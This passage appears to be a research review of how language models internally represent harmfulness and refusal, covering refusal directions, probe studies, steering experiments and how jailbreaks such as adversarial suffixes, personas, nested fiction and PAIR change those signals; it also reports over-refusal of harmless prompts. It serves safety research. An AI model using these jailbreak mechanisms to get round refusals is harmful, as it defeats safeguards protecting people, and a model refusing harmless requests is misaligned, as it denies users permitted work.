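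When training judges the model's answer rather than the user's request, the model has to recognize dangerous detail as it writes, perhaps several paragraphs into an answer that began safely. It can't know who is asking, but it can examine what it is about to tell them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was safe on dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also a more capable model, so the new training may not explain the whole difference. Judging each answer also does little to stop someone who splits a harmful project into several requests, because each answer can be harmless by itself.

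Models still find dual-use questions difficult. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. When the ambiguous requests were reworded, models answered all five wordings safely in only 53% of sets and gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in 25%. Keeping answers general did not reliably make them safe. A language-model grader marked 58% of high-level answers to the risky question as unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that first turned it into a safer task. The grader disagreed with human ratings of harm most on these ambiguous prompts.

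Uppaal and colleagues also took the ambiguous prompts that had drawn unsafe answers and asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they counted its unsafe answer as a failure to detect the risk. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they counted it as a failure to carry out the policy. Both were common, and GPT-5.4 more often failed in the second way. A model can correctly judge that a request needs a limited answer and still misjudge which details are dangerous, so some of these policy failures may come from not recognizing harm in the answer rather than from ignoring it.

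## Separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 13 chat models looks a lot like a measure of perceived harm. The subtraction that produces it compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and uses no information about whether the model refused, and steering with the direction made one model call yoga dangerous. If the direction did measure perceived harm, a low score during a successful jailbreak would suggest that the model failed to recognize the harm.

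Arditi and colleagues measured activity along the refusal direction in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They added an adversarial suffix, a string optimized to prevent refusal, to 128 harmful requests. Random suffixes of the same length left the activity high, but the optimized suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

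The suffix may have stopped the model from noticing the harm, or it may have blocked the refusal while the model still registered the harm somewhere else. Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what the direction means, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". They cite earlier work by groups led by Zheng and Zou, which argued that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zou's group found that adversarial suffixes barely changed the harmfulness representation.

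The ambiguity comes from the requests used to compute the direction. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the two sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

### More than one refusal direction

Later work found that many directions can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them by optimization instead of subtracting averages. Their algorithm starts from a random direction and adjusts it towards three goals. Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless requests unchanged, while adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

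In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, researchers found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that controlled refusal. Mixtures of these directions with positive weights also did, though less reliably as the number of directions grew.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between combine information non-linearly. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way and found several. Removing more of these together suppressed refusal more effectively, which suggests that they act through different mechanisms.

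The search selects directions only for their effect on the output, so none of this identifies a harm detector. A direction could cause a refusal by making the request seem dangerous or by pushing the model directly towards an apology. Wollschläger and colleagues call the direction obtained by subtracting averages a "harmfulness direction", which shows how easy it is to confuse harmfulness with refusal.

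In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some sets concerned crime or hate speech, while others contained prompts that were too incomplete to answer or treated the model as a human being. The team compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4–0.6, so the directions were partly aligned but clearly different.

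However, adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. With the direction from incomplete requests, Gemma refused 92% of the harmful test prompts and 94% of the benign ones, up from 50% of each. The same direction had no effect on Qwen 7B, which refused 50% and 47%. A request with a missing detail isn't dangerous, so the directions probably make models more likely to decline requests in general. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Gemma might say that it was confused, that it was not human, or that the request was immoral.

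Joad and colleagues took their main readings just before the answer. They suggest that readings from earlier positions might help separate features of the request from features of the coming answer.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues compared two such positions in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The first is the last token of the user's instruction, and the second is the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template adds its tokens. The model has the full request available at both positions, so any difference between them reflects what it computes in between.

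They used plain requests without jailbreaks and sorted them into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered served as reference groups. For the other two groups, they measured at each layer which reference group the activations were closer to.

| Group of requests | Closer to, at the end of the instruction | Closer to, just before the answer |
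|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful requests it refused | Harmless requests it answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless requests it answered | Harmful requests it refused |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by behaviour just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens and found that the last token of the instruction was the only one where both exceptional groups clustered by harmfulness in all the models.

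For the harmful requests that the models answered, this is evidence against the simplest recognition failure, in which the model represents the request as harmless from the start. Transmission failure and priority failure both remain possible.

Zhao and colleagues note an alternative explanation, that the later position might also represent harmfulness, but incorrectly. A harmful request would then be grouped with harmless ones because the model has misclassified it by that point. The grouping alone can't rule this out, so they also ran steering experiments.

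Readings at the earlier position can simply reflect the instruction's final token, as in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Unless the requests are matched, the harmful ones that a model answers could, for a reason unrelated to harm, resemble those that it refuses.

### Scores for harmfulness and refusal

To compare the two signals across requests, Zhao and colleagues turned closeness into a score. For an activation *h*, it is

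$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

where each μ is the centre of a reference group, and the result is averaged over the middle layers. An activation with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 scores +0.3, which places it on the harmful or refusing side. They call the score at the end of the instruction the model's "belief" about harmfulness, and the score just before the answer its belief about refusal. That is a generous name for a measure of resemblance, since a readable signal need not amount to recognition.

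The two scores often disagree. The models refused some harmless requests that had low harmfulness scores and high refusal scores. These refusals don't seem to come from mistaking the request for a harmful one. Something else about the request, perhaps a violent-sounding word, may lead to refusal without raising the harmfulness score.

Jailbreaks tended to produce the opposite mismatch, with refusal scores that were generally negative and some harmfulness scores that stayed high. Attacks differ, however, and *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the answer starts.

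Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by whether the chat model's activation at the end of the instruction falls into the harmful or harmless group. On persuasion prompts, which give the model reasons to help, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly using Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Persuasion was one of Latent Guard's best cases, but it also performed comparably to or better than Llama Guard on the other attacks.

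These prompts had already succeeded against the model, so Qwen2's activations contained usable evidence of harm in 75% of the cases where it complied. In the remaining quarter, the activations looked more like those for harmless requests, so the model may have failed to recognize the harm. Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, which a detector that flagged every prompt would get wrong.

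Zhao and colleagues also retrained models to accept harmful instructions. The models' behaviour reversed, but the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. The retraining seems to have changed how the models used information about harm without removing that information.

Zhao and colleagues write on the project's web page that this retraining had little effect on the refusal "belief" either, though the paper's abstract mentions only harmfulness. If so, a model can comply while its activations just before the answer still resemble those of a refusal. The later score would then correlate with behaviour in the original models without ultimately determining it.

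### The reply inversion test

In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the instruction, is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet when Zhao and colleagues added either direction to harmless requests, the models refused. Refusal rates alone therefore can't show that the directions do different things.

Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, likewise found that types of harm in the Olmo models share a region of activation space but not a single direction.

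Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion test to distinguish the effects of the two directions. They describe what a user wants and ask the model whether the request could cause harm. The model must say "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally, a harmful request leads to words of refusal and a harmless one to words of agreement, but in this test the correct answers are reversed.

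| Request | Normal answer | Change to the activations | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Making a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | Reverse the harmfulness direction | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The measured rates follow the same pattern as these examples from the slides. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model interprets the request, while the refusal direction triggers words that express refusal and generally leaves the judgement of harm unchanged.

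Zhao, the first author, confirmed to a reader on LessWrong that the "refusal rate" plotted for this test was the rate of answering "No". The reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so the refusal direction had arguably failed to produce a refusal here. Zhao replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional name for the direction, and that what it elicits may be shallower than a true refusal. He expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes say something like "No".

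That answer weakens one half of the test. If the refusal direction promotes the word "No", then an unchanged "No" about the cake is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because the direction makes that answer more likely anyway. The bomb example supports this worry. Adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and the direction more likely promoted the word, since it would be odd for a push towards refusal to make the model judge bomb-making harmless. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, also found "NO" among the few recognizable words that a refusal direction promoted in Qwen2.5 7B.

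This made-up example shows how much the test could miss. The model answers "Certainly" when a score is above zero and "No" when it is below, and the score is normally −2 for the cake and +2 for the bomb. The table compares a refusal direction that only promotes "No" with one that also makes requests seem more harmful.

| What the refusal direction does | Effect on the score | Cake | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
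| Promotes "No" by 3 | −3 | −5, "No" | −1, "No" |
| Promotes "No" by 6 and raises perceived harm by 3 | −6 + 3 = −3 | −5, "No" | −1, "No" |

The answers are identical, although perceived harm rose considerably in the second case. So the test does not show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. It suggests only that any rise in perceived harm was too small to overcome the push towards "No". A fairer test would use neutral labels such as "A" and "B" and swap them in half of the trials. Some models showed the same bias towards "No" on Dong and colleagues' tool-use questions.

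The results for the harmfulness direction are much harder to explain in other ways. Adding this direction makes a model refuse an ordinary harmless request, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether that request could cause harm. Neither a general push towards refusal nor a general push towards agreement would produce both responses. The direction must therefore affect something closer to the content of the request, even if that is a cruder feature than a considered judgement of harm.

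### How separate the two signals are

Wu and colleagues examined how the harmfulness and refusal directions relate at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They call the harmfulness direction the recognition axis and the refusal direction the execution axis, and propose that models can activate one without the other.

The method first switches off a small set of attention heads that seem responsible for refusal. It records activations for harmful and harmless requests with these heads on and off. With the heads off, the model should be unable to refuse, so the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in that condition is used as the recognition axis.

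To find the execution axis, they measure how switching the heads on changes the activation for harmful and harmless requests. The change should contain refusal and some unrelated side effects for harmful requests, but only the side effects for harmless ones. Subtracting the second change from the first should leave refusal.

In early layers, the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In later layers, their similarity moved close to that of random pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a reflex in early layers to independence in later ones, which leaves a gap that jailbreaks exploit.

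Part of the early opposition could come from the arithmetic. Let *D*<sub>on</sub> be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations with the heads on, and *D*<sub>off</sub> the same difference with them off. Treating the trained probes as differences of averages, the method gives

$$v_{\text{recognition}} \propto D_{\text{off}}, \qquad v_{\text{execution}} \propto D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}$$

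so *D*<sub>off</sub> appears in both axes with opposite signs. Suppose *D*<sub>off</sub> = (2, 0) and *D*<sub>on</sub> = (1, 0.5). These point in broadly the same direction, but their difference is (−1, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of about −0.9 with *D*<sub>off</sub>. A strongly negative value therefore doesn't require any mechanism in which recognition opposes refusal.

The low similarity in later layers is also limited evidence of independence, given what Wollschläger and colleagues found about perpendicular directions. The heads themselves may carry information about harm, because the method selects heads that strongly affect the difference between harmful and harmless activations. Switching them off could then remove some recognition of harm along with refusal.

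The more direct test used 100 ambiguous prompts, half asking for a piece of writing and half for instructions. For example, "silencing" a person could mean asking them to be quiet or seriously harming them. Wu and colleagues added the recognition axis and counted how often the models took the harmful reading.

| Model | Harmful readings before | Harmful readings after | Refusals among harmful readings after |
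|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

Steering changed how all three models interpreted the prompts, which is good evidence that the axis affects meaning. But Mistral and Qwen refused in more than 90% of the cases where they identified harm, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that moving along one axis does not activate the other. This result is consistent with the refusals that Zhao and colleagues produced with their own harmfulness direction. It suggests that the two signals are distinct but connected, with recognized harm normally leading to refusal.

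Llama behaved differently, and Wu and colleagues treat it as the clearest case of recognizing harm without refusing. Of its harmful readings, 90.5% led to dark or negative content with warnings. In one example, a calm scene by the water turned foul. But a model usually shouldn't refuse to write an unpleasant story, so the missing refusals don't show that recognition failed to reach the refusal mechanism. In the printed how-to examples, about silencing someone and making someone sleep, the steered Llama did refuse.

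The execution axis gave similarly uneven results. Adding it to harmless prompts from one dataset raised refusals from zero to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. On another dataset, the figures were 64%, 6% and 28%. Adding the axis was usually enough to cause refusal in Llama, but in the other two models refusal probably depends on more than this direction.

Wu and colleagues also amplified the recognition axis up to 20 times while the refusal heads were disabled. The output became more toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. They take this as direct evidence that recognition and refusal are separate. The result shows that refusal depends on those heads. But because the heads were disabled, the experiment can't show whether recognized harm normally causes refusal through them.

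## Whether an internal harmfulness signal amounts to recognizing harm

If a model complies with a harmful request while its activations carry a harmfulness signal, this is evidence that the model recognized the harm only if the signal reflects harm and the model uses it. A probe can be accurate even when neither condition holds. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B detected harmful content accurately, and concludes that the model's hidden states contain safety-relevant information. That conclusion concerns what an outside observer can extract, which is not enough to establish that the model recognizes harm.

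### Three grades of recognition

Harm is *decodable* if an outside observer with labelled examples can use the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It is *reportable* if the model classifies a request as harmful when asked. It is *used* if the harmfulness of a request changes how the model responds to it.

A model can have an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones without using it. Suppose an activation has two entries. One is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the other is 1 for questions and 0 for commands. If the later layers read only the question entry, a probe can still detect harm perfectly from the harm entry, but changing that entry from 1 to 0 would not change any of the model's answers. The model therefore can't report the harm, and it treats harmful and harmless requests alike.

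Base models come fairly close to representing harm without acting on it. Knowing whether a text concerns poison helps a model predict the next word, so pretraining encourages the model to represent that information, but nobody has trained the model to refuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared small base models, their chat versions, and chat versions whose refusal direction other people had removed. The best method for detecting harmful requests from the models' activations had an average AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three versions of each model differed by at most 0.013. Removing refusal changed the score by no more than 0.003, so harm was about as decodable in models that had lost the usual means of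 acting on it.

A harmfulness signal must be able to count as "used" even when the model complies, because otherwise no priority failure would involve recognition. Suppose that under some attack a model answers 70% of harmful requests and 99% of otherwise matched harmless ones. Harm still affects its decisions. If it answers 99% of both, harm makes no difference to whether it complies, however clearly a probe can detect it.

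The explanation for a harmful answer depends on what the model's internal signal represents and whether the model uses it. If the signal only tracks phrasing, the model may still have failed to recognize the harm. The answer reflects a failure to prioritize harm only if the signal represents harm and the model uses that information.

### Probes that learned phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn superficial patterns. They tested seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. In their main setup, they trained a standard classifier on the last layer's activation at the last token to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless dataset. The classifier was more than 98% accurate on other requests from the same two datasets.

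After training each probe on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and one of two sets of harmful questions, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar datasets. They summarize the losses in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but their detailed results show much larger losses on the harmful datasets than on the harmless one. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on a new harmless dataset and by 56 to 99 points on two new harmful datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. One probe missed every request in HarmBench.

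So the main error was classifying unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless. The grammatical form of the requests may explain this. The harmful training sets consist largely of questions, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench mostly contain commands, as Alpaca does. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would score very well on the training datasets and then miss almost every harmful request in AdvBench.

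A naive Bayes classifier did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, even though it only adds up evidence from individual words or short sequences of words and doesn't use the model's activations. It scored between 84% and 100%, with most scores above 95%.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their sentence patterns. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o expressed the same harmless content in different sentence patterns, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. Alarming words also caused false alarms on 40% to 80% of the XSTest questions that use them harmlessly, such as the one about killing a Python process.

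Changing the setup didn't help much. Other types of classifier also failed on the rewrites, and base models gave similar results to chat models. Probes on the middle layer classified 32% to 46% of AdvBench correctly, about the same as probes on the last layer. Even probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% on familiar data. A model has done very little processing by that layer, so a probe can score this high without the model having understood the request.

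### What the probe failures imply about the model

These experiments are good evidence that the probes depended on phrasing and trigger words, but they don't show that the models have no concept of harm. Wang and colleagues make this point too, because three of the models classified 96.5% to 100% of requests correctly when asked directly whether each request was malicious. The probes had failed to decode harm reliably from these same models.

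That result is weaker than it looks, because the models judged ordinary requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, and word counts also do well on this kind of data. A fairer comparison would test the models on the bread rewrites and the alarming but harmless questions.

The probes might also have picked up harm along with phrasing. Suppose a probe's score is

$$s = 4 \times \text{phrasing} + 1 \times \text{harm}$$

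where phrasing is 1 if a request is worded like the harmful training examples, harm is 1 if it is actually harmful, and the probe flags anything above 2.5.

| Request | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar wording | 5 | Yes |
| Harmless rewrite, same wording | 4 | Yes |
| Harmful, new wording | 1 | No |
| Harmless, new wording | 0 | No |

This probe makes both of the errors that Wang and colleagues found, even though harm always raises its score. Accuracy at a fixed cutoff can't distinguish it from a probe that ignores harm. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to check whether the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one when the wording is held fixed.

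Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that harmful requests and their harmless rewrites clustered together. But such plots show only the largest sources of variation, and harm could be a smaller one. Some of the rewrites were also unnatural, which may have caused some of the false alarms. GPT-4o had instructions to use replacements that resembled the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

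### Matched requests

Several 2026 studies compare harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which contrasts alarming but harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same words. Each test used a type of prompt the probe had not seen, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing what "kill" means in one context.

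*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on 450 pairs of requests, with both requests in a pair on the same topic. For example, one might be for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorized investigation. The probes had been trained on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests, and were not retrained for the pairs. Schwarz also compared the probes with classifiers given only the text of the requests.

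| Test | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos, XSTest | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| Tsatsos, new dataset (OR-Bench) | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |
| Schwarz, unmatched requests | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| Schwarz, main set of 70 matched pairs | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Schwarz, same pairs after training on matched pairs | 0.98–0.995 | about 0.95 |

On unmatched requests, the text alone is nearly enough to identify the harmful ones. On matched requests, the probes are much less accurate but still outperform the text-only classifiers, so they seem to detect something beyond the associations between words and labels in their training data.

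Schwarz's results resemble those of the made-up probe above. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs. But the cutoffs set on the original training sources blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests, because those also scored high. Tsatsos found the opposite error when moving between datasets. A cutoff that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. With their default cutoff, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A probe that responds to apparent danger would produce results like these.

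In the last row of the table, probes trained on the matched pairs separated them almost perfectly, but classifiers that counted words did nearly as well. Pairs that humans judge to be well matched can still contain patterns of word choice that reveal the label.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used Claude to help build more than 500,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and tried to keep the wording from giving away which was which. In one pair, a request about printing passable "twenty pound" notes becomes harmless when the notes are "stage money". A program tracked words that kept appearing on one side of the pairs so that later pairs could use them on the other. In the Qwen2.5 family, probes on every model with 3 billion or more parameters reached an AUROC of 0.95. Reaching that score took about 28,000 labelled examples for the 3-billion-parameter model and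 about 790 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

The words are the same for every model, so this improvement suggests that the probes draw on something larger models compute better. But larger models also give a probe more numbers to work with, which could account for part of the improvement. The balancing was also incomplete. After a final correction, pairs with "never" only on the harmful side still outnumbered pairs with it only on the harmless side by 7,377. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the high scores don't establish that the probes would work on requests written in another way.

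### Probes that generalize to new datasets

Some probes do work on new datasets. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca and obtained average AUROCs of at least 0.96 when one or both sides of the comparison came from a dataset not used in training. This required removing final punctuation first, because every AdvBench request ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request does. Punctuation alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

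But a new dataset can still be easy. Schwarz's text-only classifiers, trained on the same two sources, scored up to 0.987 at separating AdvBench's harmful requests from XSTest's harmless ones. XSTest's harmless prompts are hard to tell apart from their own harmful counterparts, but much easier to tell apart from AdvBench's requests, which have a distinctive style.

Training on many datasets is probably a better remedy than training on one pair. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used 29 datasets, leaving out one at a time. The best type of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on omitted datasets that contained both harmful and harmless text, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) ran a similar test with seven benchmarks and found that probes combining several layers reached 0.889, while the best single layer reached 0.842. These losses are far smaller than the drop in Wang and colleagues'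 tests, though AUROC leaves out errors caused by a poorly placed cutoff, which their accuracy figures include.

The internal signal seems to be a mixture of shortcuts and features that generalize. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), 14 of the 50 internal features that mattered most to a malicious-prompt classifier were shortcuts that stopped working on datasets left out of training, but features that generalized outnumbered them. Scores on new datasets also fall when the datasets define harm differently, because no probe can match two inconsistent sets of labels. The probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) caught most harmful content in new datasets but raised many false alarms, which the paper attributes mainly to the datasets' different standards.

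Schwarz got more encouraging results with directions computed from about 3,000 varied requests in 43 categories. The calculation gave less weight to directions in which requests vary for other reasons. Without any training on the matched pairs, these directions reached 0.94 to 0.97 on the main set, though cutoffs chosen in advance still blocked 13% to 26% of its harmless requests. So the activations contain a fairly general distinction between harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic, but the simplest probes detect it poorly.

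### Does the refusal direction track grammar?

A more radical objection is that the refusal direction mainly tracks grammar and has little to do with danger. One such direction is computed by contrasting phrases of refusal, such as "I can't", with phrases of agreement, such as "Of course". A sentence's score along this direction depends much more on whether it is a command or a statement than on whether its subject is dangerous. A command to explain how to make a candle can even score higher than the same command about a bomb.

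This doesn't fully apply to the direction Arditi and colleagues found. They subtracted activations on harmless instructions from activations on harmful ones, so a general difference between commands and statements should largely cancel out. The candle result concerns a direction built from the wording of replies, and there was no reason to expect such a direction to measure danger.

The objection is right that a direction can control refusal without measuring danger, as Joad and colleagues' direction from incomplete requests did in Gemma. There is also good evidence that signals for harm and for instructions can be confused. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) examined a direction used to detect malicious commands planted in the material an agent reads. The direction also flagged 98% of planted commands with harmless goals. But when only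 the goal changed, malicious and harmless goals were still separable, with scores averaging 0.97 across the later layers, or 0.89 when the harmless goals involved a similar action. The original direction mostly detected planted instructions, but information about harm was also present.

### From decodable to used

Better-matched pairs can show that a signal reflects harm, but not that the model uses the signal. Showing that requires a causal test, and none of the matched-pair probe studies above includes one.

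A model may also contain several signals of harmfulness that a probe can detect, and use only some of them. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the activations at all the prompt's tokens and another from those at the last token before the answer. The two directions were about 73° apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless requests very well. Removing the last-token direction barely affected detection from the whole prompt. The direction a probe finds may therefore not be the one that later layers use.

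Steering gives more direct evidence about the model's own processing. Steering along Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction influenced both what a model reported in the reply inversion test and whether it refused. Wu and colleagues also used steering to change how models interpreted ambiguous prompts. The wording of each prompt stayed the same, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the effect.

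However, a signal can influence a model's behavior without accurately tracking harm. Models that refuse to explain how to kill a Python process are presumably reacting to the word "kill". In such a model, a probe that detects trigger words could be reading the same signal the model uses. That signal would be decodable, reportable and used by the model, but still a poor measure of harm. This objection applies less to Zhao and colleagues' signal, because their detector did well on harmless requests that had been wrongly refused. A simple detector of alarming words would probably have flagged those requests.

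The most convincing design combines matched requests with an intervention. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of their harmless partners. The experimenter reruns each harmful request, replacing its score along the harmfulness direction with its partner's score and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If refusals fall to 10%, most of harm's effect on the decision passes through that signal. If they fall only to 88%, the signal is readable but has almost no effect on refusal by itself. Exchanging scores also keeps the signal within its natural range, whereas steering can push a model into a state that no ordinary request produces.

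Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play study, which pairs requests by topic and form and then reverses some of the internal changes, comes closest to this design. To explain a jailbreak, experimenters also need to make the exchange while the model is processing the attack. Even if a model uses the signal on plain requests, an attack could leave the signal readable but stop later layers from responding to it.

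## How different jailbreaks change the two signals

A jailbreak could produce a harmful answer by weakening the model's harmfulness signal, by weakening its refusal signal, or by adding a pull to comply that outweighs both. Studies disagree about what attacks do to these signals, partly because they tested different attacks and measured the signals in different places.

### Evidence that jailbreaks lower perceived harm

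Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. Four of their seven chat models (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) were easy to jailbreak, and the other three, all Llama models, resisted most attacks. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one that kept most of the words, then compared the activations for the two versions at the end of the instruction.

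In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activation at the end of the instruction clearly less similar to the harmfulness direction than it was for the same requests without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

Attacks that lowered the signal more did not clearly work more often. In Qwen, attacks that hide the harmful question among several writing tasks lowered the signal most, but one of them worked on 30% of requests. An "evil confidant" persona lowered it less and worked on 96%.

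Where in the prompt the activation is measured may explain some of this. In the printed examples, the two attacks with the largest drops end with a harmless task, a cookie recipe in one and a haiku about Kant in the other, while the persona prompt ends with the harmful question. An activation at the end of a cookie request may look harmless even if the model represented the harm a few sentences earlier. When Ball and colleagues used a harmfulness direction averaged over all tokens, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

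They also ran a causal test. For each type of attack, they averaged the activation changes that the jailbreak caused to get a "jailbreak vector". Subtracting this vector while the model processed an attack usually restored refusal, even if the vector came from a different type of attack. They then removed the harmfulness component from the vectors and repeated the test. Every attack had originally succeeded, so a 100% success rate would mean that subtracting the vector had no effect.

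| Model | Success after subtracting the full vector | Without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Removing the harmfulness component eliminated most of the vectors' advantage over a random vector in the Vicuna models but almost none of it in MPT, so something else must account for most of the effect in MPT. Even the Vicuna result is ambiguous, because adding this harmfulness direction to harmless questions makes the models refuse. The direction could restore refusal by making the model recognize harm again, or it could contain some of the refusal signal and push towards refusal directly.

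Ball and colleagues suggest two explanations for attacks that work without lowering the signal much. The model may recognize the harm but fail to trigger refusal, or its training to follow instructions may take precedence. These correspond closely to transmission failure and priority failure.

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues also conclude that jailbreaks mislead a model about whether a prompt is harmful. They trained probes at every layer of five Llama and Vicuna models to separate harmful prompts from safe ones, using the prompt's last token. They then applied the probes to seven kinds of attack. Most attacks looked safe to the probes in roughly the first 10 layers. In Llama 2 7B, attacks that used code, nested tasks or nested fiction still looked safe in the last layers, but prompts from PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request until the target answers,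 looked harmful again by then.

The early-layer result is weak evidence, because the probes only became highly accurate after about the tenth layer. The later results may reflect refusal more than harm. Two of the three probe types found a direction with words like "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal at the last token of the prompt.

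He and colleagues also identified the attention head in Llama 2 7B that contributed most to refusal and the one that contributed most to agreement. They scaled the heads' activity so that the refusal head scored 1 on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head scored 1 on safe prompts. Nested fiction reduced the refusal head's score to 0.10. PAIR left it at 0.9997 but raised the agreement head's score from −0.02 to 0.98. They say that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, but PAIR only strengthened agreement. In the toy model's terms, the pull to comply rose while the push towards refusal stayed the same, as priority failure predicts.

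Across the five models, attacks that the probe scored as safer also shifted these heads more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. These correlations are weaker evidence that perceived harm drives refusal than they seem. The team chose the heads by how strongly they promoted words like "Sure" and "Sorry", and took those words from the probe's direction, so the two measures were likely to correlate.

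### Evidence that the harm signal survives

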